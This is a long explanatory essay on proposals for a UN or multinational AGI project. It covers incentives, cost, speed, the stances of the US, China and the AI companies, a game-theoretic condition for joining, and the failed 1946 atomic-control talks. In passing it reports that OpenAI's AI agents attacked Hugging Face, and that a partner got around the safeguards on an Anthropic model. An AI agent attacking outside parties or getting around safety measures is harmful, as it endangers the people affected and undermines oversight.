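# Could the UN or another international organisation run an AGI project? Incentives, speed and untested governance

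## What an international AGI project would be, and the case that it is hard to build

An international AGI project would have several governments jointly sponsor and oversee the building of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do the mental work people do. Nobody runs such a project today. Companies, mostly American and Chinese, build the most capable AI systems. Under the proposal, the United Nations, a new treaty organisation or a consortium of states would build AGI instead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raises the best-known practical objections in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* (2025): those who now hold power and money may have no reason to agree, international organisations are often slow, and none has ever run a competitive AI effort.

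### The terms

AGI means AI that can do essentially all economically useful mental work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note from the research organisation Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill also requires the system to be cheaper than the people it replaces, at every level of expertise. He acknowledges that some others mean much less by the term. The glossary of *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) sets a lower standard, defining AGI as systems about as capable as humans across the vast majority of intellectual tasks. Companies will presumably meet this lower standard sooner, which leaves governments less time to set anything up.

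A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest capability that any model has reached so far. This definition comes from the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power. An older approach defined the frontier by the scale of training. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, used the largest training runs yet carried out, which at the time of writing meant about 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The newer definition is harder for an organisation that hopes to compete. Enough money will get a project past a fixed threshold, but to stay at the frontier it must match the best existing model, which improves every few months.

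Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. The word can refer to the chips or to the number of operations they perform. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so a project that employs many people from many countries has a security problem from its first day. A treaty organisation is a body that states create by agreement, with its own organs, budget and voting rules. The agreement binds only the states that join it, and usually takes effect only once enough of them have ratified it.

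### Three kinds of project, and what is not a project

A project inside the United Nations would answer to organs that already exist, chiefly the General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, and the Security Council, where any of five permanent members can veto a decision. A new treaty body could also be open to every state but write its own rules on votes, money and staff. Bostrom mentions something like this, an idealised version of the UN that states might set up for the purpose. A coalition would be much smaller, founded by a handful of governments that trust one another or control something the project needs. MacAskill's preferred version, which he calls "Intelsat for AGI" after a satellite organisation of the 1960s, starts with the United States, its closest intelligence partners and several countries that supply the chip industry.

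An international project need not bring the main rivals together. Belfield favours a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies, and considers a joint American and Chinese project neither feasible nor desirable because the technology has military uses and the risk of espionage is too high.

People often call for a "CERN for AI", after the European particle physics laboratory, but the label covers very different proposals. RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorted them into five distinct concepts and found no consistent opinion on the form, function or purpose of such a body. Bostrom's "CERN for AGI" could be a club of Western allies or a fully global undertaking, and an argument against one may not apply to the other.

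Running a project is also different from regulating or inspecting other people's. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, listed eight functions that international bodies might perform. One is developing frontier AI, and the others include building scientific consensus, setting safety standards, monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. An inspectorate needs access to laboratories and staff who can judge what they find there, whereas a developer needs its own compute and researchers, the ability to keep its model weights secret, and a product comparable to the companies' latest.

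Most international activity on AI aims to regulate it rather than build it. In November 2026 the UN's secretary-general asked states to put AI safety safeguards in place within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026). The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition to stop AI from advancing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people. Regulators most often cite the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) as a model. Its inspectors work inside nuclear facilities that others own.

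Accascina (2026), in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side*, observed that no multilateral body has technical staff who can examine a laboratory's work, and that the UN has no meaningful presence in the places where companies produce frontier AI. A UN developer would therefore have no existing technical office to build on.

### Why anyone wants one

The case for sharing control of an AGI project begins with how much power the first builder might gain. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to reach superintelligence could, among other things, automate more than 99% of the economy, disarm other military powers without bloodshed and block everyone else from developing superintelligence. These possibilities are speculative, as the paper acknowledges, but a reader who gives them even a modest probability has a reason to care who sits on the project's board.

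The most obvious attraction of an international project is legitimacy. About 4.2% of the world's people live in the United States, so on Bostrom's figures, a project run by the US government alone would exclude the other 95.8% from ownership and influence. A joint project could also share the profits and the technology by formal agreement. It could reduce racing, in which developers skimp on safety for fear that a competitor will finish first. Ho and colleagues suggest that a technologically strong neutral coalition would make the consequences of falling behind less severe. And if several governments must approve the most important decisions, no single country can use the system to dominate the others or its own citizens.

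Bostrom disputes little of this. He grants that a "CERN for AGI" might be fairer than a national project and more acceptable to several great powers, and that people might find it more fitting for governments to develop AGI together than for a corporation in someone else's country to do it. His doubts are about how feasible it would be to set up such a project.

### Bostrom's objection, claim by claim

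The objection takes up one paragraph of a paper that instead recommends AGI companies whose shares people and governments around the world can buy, under rules that the host government sets. That paragraph makes several claims, which need different evidence.

One is about consent. A plan is incentive-compatible if each party whose consent it needs does better by joining and complying than by staying out. Bostrom thinks a UN project may fail this test for "current power-holders and potential funders", and so may have little chance of ever existing. The power-holders are the governments, companies and investors that now control frontier AI or the means to build it. According to a LessWrong explainer on the paper, *open global investment comparisons and critique*, the reason is that development under the UN would take power away from incumbents. Bostrom also writes in the paper that AI firms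 would probably rather pursue their own AGI efforts than accept contract work from an international body, and that many governments might struggle to find the money.

The cost is uncertain. Belfield, extrapolating in 2024, expected a single frontier training run to cost $10 billion to $100 billion within a decade, and the computing cluster behind it roughly ten times as much. MacAskill, also extrapolating, expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of this decade and doubts that governments would easily put that much into one project. Cheaper training methods could make both estimates too high. At either estimate, this would still be one of the most expensive projects governments have ever tried to fund together.

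Another claim is that an international project would be too slow, because of two separate delays. States may take a long time to agree on a project, especially one embedded in treaties. Once the project exists, it may decide and act too slowly to keep up with companies. Either delay could occur without the other. If AGI is only a few years away, the first alone could mean that the project starts too late.

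Bostrom offers little direct evidence on either delay. In his conclusion, he says the history of international organisations suggests that the modest proposals in a 2024 UN report could take many years or decades to grow into something like the IAEA. The IAEA is an inspectorate, and an AGI developer might take longer to set up because it needs much more. But a few determined states with money might also move faster than a universal agency whose members have to accept inspectors on their own soil. The LessWrong explainer puts set-up time at months for Bostrom's model and years for any model like CERN or Intelsat, but many entries in its comparison are the writers' own judgement.

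An international AGI project would also lack a track record. Bostrom notes that no international governance organisation operates a frontier AGI effort, and that no national government is publicly known to run one either. He adds that any structure states invented for an international project would be relatively untested compared with corporate and property law. A 2023 survey by Ho and colleagues supports the point about international organisations. It names bodies that build consensus or set standards but lists none under the heading of developing frontier AI. This lack of precedent is not a record of failure, and it counts just as much against a national project. It supports only the narrower claim that companies are the one arrangement with a history of doing this work.

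Bostrom also argues that espionage and the theft of model weights would be hard to prevent in a project whose researchers and managers came from nearly 200 countries, some of them perhaps with diplomatic protection. CERN never faced this problem because nobody needs to keep fundamental physics secret. Security would be easier with fewer member countries, but he expects that even a broad coalition of allies could find it daunting.

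Bostrom argues that an international AGI project looks harder to set up and to run than other arrangements with some realistic prospect of adoption. He hedges almost every step of the argument with a "may" or a "might", and he does not say that such a project is impossible or that it would be worse than the alternatives if it existed. A defender could answer him by showing either that the joint project is about as attainable as its competitors or that its extra legitimacy is worth some extra risk of failure.

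Consent can also change. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, argues that states accepted nuclear inspections, which they might otherwise have found too expensive or too intrusive, because they strongly believed that nuclear war was an unacceptable danger. A similar fear of AI could change what governments will sign. Bostrom replies to arguments of this type that circumstances dramatic enough to make a joint project feasible might make his own model feasible too. He allows for exceptions, since China, for instance, might close its own AGI programmes for an intergovernmental project but refuse to do so for an American company.

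A joint project would still have rivals, and in the paper Bostrom doubts that any version now feasible would be large enough to gain a clear lead. The project would have to outpace the companies or get governments to ban them from racing. A ban would let the project avoid a contest it might lose, but it would need the agreement of every state capable of hosting a competitor, which is far more consent than the project itself would require.

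### MacAskill's comparison

MacAskill is more hopeful than Bostrom about international projects but no more hopeful about the UN. In January 2026 he compared a coalition of democracies that includes the United States with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Where the coalition does better | Where the coalition does worse |
|---|---|---|
| UN-led global project | More feasible; fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; less exposed to stalemate in the Security Council | Less legitimate; less likely to include China, with a risk of racing or conflict |
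| Project of the US government alone | More constraint on any one country; more legitimate; formal benefit-sharing more likely; perhaps a larger lead | More bureaucracy, and so a risk of falling behind or of incompetence; secrets harder to keep |
| Private companies under regulation | A monopoly more likely, with less racing; perhaps better security | More centralised, with a risk of abuse of power and less innovation |

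He lists his reasons against the UN in a table, with a single line for each. One is stalemate, which could arise because the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a Security Council resolution, and at least three of them would have opposing interests in who controls AGI. A UN agency with its own governing board, like the World Health Organization, could keep the veto out of its daily business, but not if it relied on the Council to enforce a ban on competing projects.

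The worry about concessions to authoritarian countries is more about how good the result would be than how likely it is. MacAskill expects democracies to govern AGI with more reflection and compromise. He also expects the members of a coalition to insist on checks because each fears domination by the others. Governments outside the coalition would probably not see this as an advantage.

The coalition is more feasible because its founders would not include China. The drawback, shown in the last column, is that a shared project was partly meant to end China's rivalry with the United States. Forethought's plan does encourage China to join later. MacAskill holds his overall view tentatively, and his main hesitations include bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the research as closer to work in progress, with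 no current plan to continue most of it.

An allied project could also be hard to build, even if it is easier than a UN project. When Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven properties, the allied one came first on five, including legitimacy and safety, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements. Combined with MacAskill's, they make a UN-led project the least feasible of the four options.

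### Three questions for the precedents

States have already tried to share atomic energy, seabed minerals, satellites and rockets, and since 2023 they have founded several bodies for AI. These cases are evidence of how states behave when they try to share a valuable technology, which further argument about incentives will not settle. The cases are very different, but we can compare them by asking the same three questions about each.

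The organisation needed the consent of every party whose refusal would have made it fail or left it ineffective. Whether each party consented depended largely on its outside option, meaning what it expected to get by staying out.

We measure the time from the first serious proposal for a body until it did what its founders created it to do, which can be many years after the founding agreement was signed. We separately measure how long established bodies took to make ordinary decisions.

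To judge whether an international AGI project could compete, we need to look at organisations that had rivals. One that had a monopoly, or made something nobody else wanted to make, may have been a great success without having to keep pace with anyone.

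## What today's power-holders would give up

A global AGI project would need the consent of the US government, China, the leading AI companies and, in practice, their investors. An allied coalition could start without China but not without the others. All four are already pursuing AI in other ways, and most are doing well from it, so a joint project would have to offer them more than they could expect without it.

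### The United States

The United States has the best alternative to joining a joint project. Most of the leading AI companies are American, and in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, written for Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that the country has about nine times as much AI compute as China. Parrack considers this a more important advantage than a research lead of a few months. As AI improves, a country with more compute can run more AI researchers and more experiments in parallel. In a joint project, the US government would therefore have to share an asset whose value may be rising.

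The government also decides who may use American models. On 12 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic switched off its most capable models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every customer. It had received an export-control order to suspend access for foreign nationals, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign staff, Gold (2026) reported for CNN in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use, and the government said a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, had found a way around them. Anthropic answered that the method was simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

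The ban ended in two steps. In late June, the Commerce Department let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to American organisations it considered "trusted", according to *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Gokkoyun, 2026). On 30 June, 18 days after the shutdown, the department lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had first committed to look for and fix security risks in Fable. The same article says the government ordered OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners, though CNN describes this as a request.

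No foreign government had a say in any of this. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, argues that the administration wanted to solve a domestic security problem and did not seriously consider what the order would do to allies. An ally that has been through this has good reason to want part-ownership of a frontier model. But the United States would have to limit its power to issue such orders. Without some legal protection, the government could bar foreign researchers in a joint project on American soil from their own model overnight.

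US officials have repeatedly rejected global control of AI. *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026) is the fullest statement of this position. Kratsios, who directs the White House science and technology office, told the New Delhi summit in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He warned governments against international efforts that would be merely symbolic or would take away their self-determination, and offered them American exports instead. They could buy chips, data centres and models, run them at home under their own control, and borrow from US development agencies to pay for them. A country that accepts gets its own AI infrastructure but no vote on which frontier models American companies train.

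In September 2026 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Borenstein, 2026, *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?*). Kratsios repeated the message at the Security Council the next day and asked international bodies to stick to sharing best practices (The Indian Express, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*). Trump also said that "whoever wins super intelligence wins", using his new official name for AI (Stan, 2026, *Trump tells the UN that AI is now 'super intelligence'*). A government that believes this will be reluctant to share a lead.

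These statements rule out a UN project for as long as the administration holds to them, but they don't clearly rule out a coalition. Kratsios and Trump were attacking regulation by global bodies, not responding to a proposal to build AGI jointly under American leadership. The administration does endorse some international texts, although doing so concedes far less than sharing the country's most valuable technology would. Brookings notes that the United States endorsed the Delhi Declaration at the summit where Kratsios spoke, along with 91 countries and international organisations, after refusing to join the previous year's statement in Paris.

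Allies have some bargaining power. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only supplier of a roughly $100 million machine that the chip industry depends on. But Leicht points out that the United States can bargain with allies one at a time. If several of them began an AGI project without it, Washington could, for example, offer Britain large data-centre investments and a broad exemption from export controls in return for leaving. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join at all, and thinks the remaining members would have to commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure in advance to keep the group together.

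### China

China has less compute than the United States and a worse chance of finishing first, so it should find a joint project more attractive. It could gain access to a frontier system that it might not build in time, and some assurance that an American system would not dominate it. In exchange, it would have to open its laboratories to foreigners and probably give up an independent programme.

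China's public statements favour cooperation on AI without calling for companies to give up control of their models. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that no single country should dominate AI and urged international cooperation on its development, according to Gulf News' *Trump brands global AI rules a 'globalist scheme' in UN address*. This could mean joint research, help for poorer countries or work through WAICO, the AI cooperation organisation that China sponsors, none of which would require a Chinese company to hand over its model weights.

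In September China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, asked the Security Council for stronger regulatory frameworks, emergency mechanisms and cross-border cooperation. Xi visited the White House a day later and spoke of better communication and of keeping AI under human control. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) reports both events but mentions no Chinese offer to pool compute or build a shared system. Neither China nor the United States joined the leaders of more than 20 countries who called for binding safety measures that month.

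China's outside option is also better than one would infer from the compute figures. Clément Delangue, a founder of the AI platform Hugging Face, told the Security Council that his company had used a Chinese model to defend itself against an attack by OpenAI's AI agents. It chose the Chinese model because comparable American tools were more restricted, according to Mint's *AI at UNGA 2026* (2026). Because foreign companies already choose Chinese models for some jobs, China does not need to accept whatever terms Washington offers.

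### The companies and their investors

Kratsios said in February that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026. He also said that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. An international project would have to raise a similar amount of money every year or rent computing capacity from the companies it was meant to replace.

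Investors have a claim on any profits from this spending. Anthropic was preparing a stock-market listing in September that could value it at more than $2 trillion, according to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*. Buying out that one company at that price would cost about twice what MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost at the end of the decade. OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a listing, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has ruled out going public in 2026 because of safety concerns, according to Zee News' *It can take over the internet* (2026).

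Governments could pass laws to take over the AI companies or ban them from competing with the project. But investors who saw this coming might stop paying for new data centres years before the project could take over the work. Giving investors shares in the project would avoid that problem, but it would leave less profit for the member states, many of which would be joining for that profit.

A joint project could offer the companies several things besides money. *My recent lecture at Berkeley* gives the most detailed list. In it, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, proposes a "CERN for AI" in which companies and countries gradually merge their frontier work. He suggests that companies might join to avoid being nationalised or regulated out of existence, for the prestige, or because they think it is right. Chip makers and energy suppliers could profit from selling to the project. Brundage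 doubts that a joint project would necessarily hurt the industry's finances, but he accepts that some versions could make AI companies' share prices collapse.

An international project could also release AI companies from a race that several of their leaders say they dislike. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) explains that a company that holds back a model for a week may lose customers, investors and researchers to a rival, so nobody wants to slow down first. OpenAI did pause its largest training run for a few weeks after discovering how good its Astra model was at hacking. Outside testers then told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and the company released it anyway.

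### When joining pays

A party does better by joining if its share of a joint project, allowing for the chance that the project ends in disaster, is worth more than going alone, allowing for the same chance there. In symbols, it joins if

(1 − j) × sV > (1 − a) × [pV + (1 − p)L]

where V is the value of the prize, s the party's share in the joint project, p its chance of winning alone and L what it gets if someone else wins. The letters j and a stand for the risk of losing everything in the joint project and in the race.

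The following numbers are invented to illustrate the condition, and are not estimates. A leader has a 70% chance of winning a prize of 100 and gets 10 if it loses. Going alone is worth 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 10 = 73. A 52% share of the same prize is worth 52, so the leader refuses. (The 52% matches the voting share that one plan would give the United States, though a share of votes need not be a share of profits.)

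Now suppose that going alone carries a 40% risk of losing everything and the joint project a 10% risk. The value of going alone falls to 0.6 × 73 = 43.8 and that of the joint project to 0.9 × 52 = 46.8, so the leader joins. The table adds a single rival, which has the remaining 30% chance of winning and would hold the remaining 48% of the project.

| | Alone, no risk of disaster | Joint, no risk of disaster | Alone, 40% risk | Joint, 10% risk |
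|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 73 | 52 | 43.8 | 46.8 |
| Rival | 37 | 48 | 22.2 | 43.2 |
| Together | 110 | 100 | 66 | 90 |

The rival gains by joining in both cases, but the leader needs persuading. If there is no risk of disaster, no split of the project would leave both better off than racing. Together they expect 110 from the race, because the loser still gets something, but only 100 from the project. With the risks included, the project is worth 24 more than the race, and the two can bargain over the difference. The leader could demand up to about 75% of the project before the rival did better by walking out.

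However, modest changes in these estimates would make the leader refuse. If the joint project's risk stays at 10%, the leader joins only if it puts the risk of going alone above about 36%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, once gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*. If that figure is treated as the risk of going alone, it is too low for the leader to join. The leader would also refuse at the original 40% risk if it thought its chance of winning was 80% instead of 70%.

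The decision to join therefore depends heavily on how a government sees the danger. Trump told the General Assembly that the people who now warn of AI killing everyone are the same ones who exaggerated global warming. A president who thinks that is in the first half of the table, where the leader refuses to join. A government that considers disaster much worse than getting nothing would be more willing to join. If disaster is valued at −100 instead of 0, going alone at a 40% risk is worth 3.8 and joining is worth 36.8.

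The example so far assumes that everybody keeps the agreement. Suppose instead that the leader gets 46.8 if the rival complies but only 20 if the rival secretly races ahead with what it learned in the project. The leader then has to be about 89% sure that the rival will comply before joining beats 43.8. Few people in Washington or Beijing trust the other side that much, and inspectors would struggle to provide that assurance. According to the op-ed in The New Indian Express, a data centre training its own successor looks just like one answering questions about recipes when seen from outside.

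The same op-ed describes a preprint that models a similar race between two players. The preprint comes from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, an organisation that campaigns on risks from AI. Both players may pause, both may race, both may want to pause but fear betrayal, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints to catch up. The outcome depends on the size of the leader's advantage, the value of winning and the harm from losing control. In the model, a greater fear of catastrophe stops the laggard from sprinting, but cutting its supply of chips does not. If the model is right, shared evidence about dangerous incidents would do more to bring China into an agreement than tighter export controls.

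### What the company leaders have asked for

Some of the people who run AI companies already think the danger is large. One of them, Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, said at Davos in January 2026 that he had always dreamed of an international equivalent of CERN for the final steps to AGI. The world's best scientists would take those steps together, perhaps with philosophers, economists and social scientists. But he added that a slowdown would be useless unless the whole world agreed on at least some minimum standards, and that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment". New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026) reproduces these remarks from a newsletter by Robert Wright.

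He was answering a question about a pause, not offering to hand over his laboratory. Later, in July, he proposed something more modest, an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release (Sharma, 2026, *From AI race to AI brakes*).

That month employees of the leading American companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,300 people eventually signed it, according to Fist and Khan's *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, and Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, among them. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down automated AI research. That effort would produce ways of monitoring and limiting AI, while the companies would go on building the models.

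Amodei went further on 12 September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. He proposes three steps:

- independent evaluators inside every frontier company, with access like an employee's;
- coordination among companies in democratic countries, with an exemption from antitrust law so that they can agree on limits;
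- an attempt to coordinate with China, starting with a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons and going as far as a full pause.

Singh (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". Within three days, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax".

On 23 September Altman and Amodei addressed the Security Council. Altman said that laboratories in San Francisco could not make the most important decisions alone. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he also said that no person, company or country should be able to use the strongest models to impose its worldview on everyone else. Amodei asked for common testing standards, better verification, international reporting of serious incidents and a ban on using AI to develop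 biological weapons.

None of this is support for giving up ownership. An evaluator working inside Anthropic may find that a model is unsafe, but Anthropic still owns the model and collects the revenue. A full pause would cost the companies more, but they would still keep their weights, staff and data centres. Altman's remarks about democratic decisions come closest to conceding control, but a government can set rules for a company without owning any of it.

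Slowing down could still help a joint project by creating the verification tools it would need and getting rivals used to trusting them. But it could also remove the leader's reason to join. If agreed limits cut the risk of going alone from 40% to 20% in the earlier example, going alone would be worth 58.4, compared with 46.8 for joining. A government or company that can make the race safer and keep its lead will usually prefer that to sharing. Parrack's argument supports this, since a United States with nine times China's compute could slow down by itself and stay ahead.

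### Is the obstacle interests or a missing plan?

Brundage offers a more hopeful explanation of why nobody has signed up. When a student asked him why a "CERN for AI" was controversial, he answered that it might go against some parties' interests, but he later called that the wrong answer. He decided the biggest obstacle was that nobody had written a detailed plan that dealt with the obvious worries about feasibility, "in particular alignment with corporate and national incentives". He wrote this when the second Trump administration's AI policy was still uncertain, before Bostrom's paper and well before the appeals of September 2026.

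Brundage's explanation is closer to Bostrom's than it first appears, because a plan that aligned everyone's incentives would by definition solve the problem Bostrom raises. They differ over whether anyone could write such a plan. Brundage thinks the interests of companies and states are flexible enough for a good design to align them, and he suggests two ways to begin.

The first is to proceed in small steps. One company puts 1% of its compute into the project, a second does the same, the first raises its contribution to 3%, and so on, so that nobody takes a large risk on the others' good faith. He would combine this with conditional commitments, which bind members only once enough others have signed. Members would also work on secure chips and data centres first, then on safety, and pool their most advanced capabilities last.

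Contributing in stages is a sensible answer to the problem of trust, because a party that cheats early gains little and the others find out before they have contributed much. It is less likely to persuade a leader that expects to win. That leader gives up almost nothing in the small early rounds, but at some point the project has to become the main place where frontier AI gets built. The leader then faces the same choice between 73 and 52, unless it has become more afraid of the race in the meantime. Staging also takes time, because each round has to wait for the last one while the companies outside keep improving their models.

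Brundage does not say who would own and sell what the project produces, though he calls this a key question. For investors it is the main question, because until they know the answer they cannot compare a share in the project with the shares they already hold.

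## The 1946 plan for an international atomic authority

Brundage thinks a joint AI project lacks support mainly because nobody has written a detailed plan for one. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, had a detailed plan for sharing a dangerous technology. It offered to give up its bombs and transfer its nuclear plants to a new UN authority. The talks went on for more than three years and ended without an agreement.

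The idea of sharing control of the atomic bomb emerged before the bomb was built. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and start negotiating before an arms race began. Bohr thought his meeting with Roosevelt had made an impact, but according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), its main effect was to make Roosevelt wonder whether Bohr was a security risk.

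Governments began to support the idea after Hiroshima. The United States, Britain and Canada called for international control in November 1945, and the Soviet Union agreed the next month to a UN commission on the subject. The General Assembly created the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 24 January 1946.

### Why the authors preferred ownership to inspection

The American plan came from a report that five consultants to the State Department wrote in less than eight weeks. They included Robert Oppenheimer, who had run the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos, and David Lilienthal, who chaired a large public power company. It is usually called the Acheson–Lilienthal report, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, who led the committee above the consultants.

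Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first tried to design an inspection system, but gave up because peaceful and military nuclear work share most of the same steps. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for bombs, so an inspector has to work out what the owner intends. One plant for separating uranium would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of scientists and probably even students. The consultants doubted that good scientists would want such a dreary job. Inspectors who did no research would also fall behind, and could miss a factory that used a principle they didn't know.

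The Acheson-Lilienthal Report gave even more weight to rivalry between countries. It argued that if every country ran its own nuclear plants, each would suspect the others of cheating, and that suspicion would give them all a reason to cheat.

The 1946 plan proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the UN. The authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium, and run the mines, the refineries and every plant that could make material for a bomb. It would also do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do safer work under licence, such as making medical isotopes or running small research reactors.

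Ownership by the Authority would make cheating much easier to spot. If only the Authority could mine uranium, any other uranium mine would be a violation, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore, so inspectors would only have to find the mine. They would also work alongside people developing the technology, so they would know what to look for.

The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. They accepted that it could never defend a plant against the host country's army, so they wanted to spread its plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized those on its soil, others would have similar ones within reach.

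The consultants wrongly assumed that uranium and plutonium could be "denatured", making them useless for bombs but still usable as fuel, and they relied on this to leave some power stations in national hands. The public had doubts straight away, and scientists from the bomb project met to reconsider the question within two weeks of publication, according to the State Department's press release *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946). Zaidi and Dafoe state that such denaturing is not technically possible. Without it, the Authority would have needed to run or closely watch even more of the industry.

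### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the plan to the UN commission, largely because Congress trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants and wrote his own version.

*The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946), a speech given on 14 June, kept the Authority but would let it manage some dangerous work without owning it. The consultants had wanted early warning of a violation, so that other countries had time to respond. Baruch's main addition was punishment, with penalties fixed in advance by the treaty for offences such as possessing a bomb or seizing one of the Authority's plants. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto a punishment. He warned that a country that seized a plant might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

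Acheson and Henry Wallace, the commerce secretary, thought the veto was the wrong thing to fight over. If a great power broke the treaty, the only serious sanction was war, and other countries could go to war whatever the Security Council decided. But Baruch had made so much of the issue in public that he could hardly back down.

The order of steps mattered more. The Authority would first survey the world's uranium, so the Soviet Union would have to open its territory early. The United States would release its knowledge in stages and give up its bombs only once the controls were working. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, because Washington could learn about Soviet uranium and then abandon the process, having given up little. They treat the early survey as one of Baruch's changes, but the consultants, Barnard and colleagues, had also made raw materials the Authority's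 first job. They reassured American readers that the United States would still be in a favourable position if the plan broke down halfway.

### The Soviet answer and the votes

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied on 19 June with a plan that reversed the order. Countries would ban the bomb and destroy their stocks first, and work out the details of supervision afterwards.

| | Acheson–Lilienthal report | Baruch | Gromyko |
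|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs dangerous nuclear work | A UN authority, as owner | A UN authority, as owner or manager | Each country |
| When the US gives up its bombs | At a later stage, to be negotiated | Once controls are working | Within three months of the treaty taking effect |
| How violators are punished | Mostly left to other countries' response | Penalties fixed in the treaty | Under each country's own laws |
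| Security Council veto | Left open | Removed for punishments | Kept |

Each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. Gromyko's plan required the United States to disarm before it could check whether the Soviet Union was building a bomb, while Baruch's required the Soviet Union to reveal its mines and laboratories when the Americans were still armed. The United States also held the first post-war nuclear test on 1 July, 17 days after Baruch spoke, according to *The Beginnings of the Cold War*, a history on the Atomic Archive website.

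In July Gromyko rejected the American proposals as a whole and in their separate parts. The commission then asked its scientists whether control was technically possible. They reported in the autumn that they saw no scientific reason to think it was impossible, but they had deliberately not considered the politics.

Baruch forced a vote on 30 December 1946, and the commission adopted a report based on his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in the New York Herald Tribune article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that the veto over punishments was the only major point of difference. Gromyko had agreed that inspectors could take everyday decisions by majority vote.

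That was too optimistic. Diplomatic tact probably helps explain why no one voted against the report. The Australian delegation to the United Nations cabled its Department of External Affairs that it had suggested the two objectors might abstain and list the passages they disliked. When the Security Council sent the report back in March 1947, the disagreements turned out to be much wider. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for the US Congress, lists disagreements over what strict control required, whether to ban the bomb in a separate treaty, and whether the Authority should be allowed to study atomic weapons.

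In September 1947 the commission adopted a second report, again with ten votes in favour, but this time the Soviet Union voted against it and only Poland abstained. In its third report, in May 1948, the commission admitted that the talks were deadlocked. That summer the Soviet Union vetoed a Security Council resolution approving all three reports. In the autumn the General Assembly backed the majority's plan by 40 votes to 6, with 4 abstentions, but its resolution was not binding. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and in November the Assembly agreed to suspend the talks.

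The commission received a plan less than a year after Hiroshima and voted on it about six months later, so slow procedure doesn't explain this failure. The next three years of meetings brought the two main powers no closer to agreement.

### What each side stood to lose

American officials overestimated how long they could stay ahead. Barnard and colleagues expected the situation to change profoundly within five to twenty years. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. His confidence rested partly on a secret effort to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97% of output. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb less than four years later. A leader that expects to stay ahead for twenty years will ask for much more in return for sharing than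 one that expects only four.

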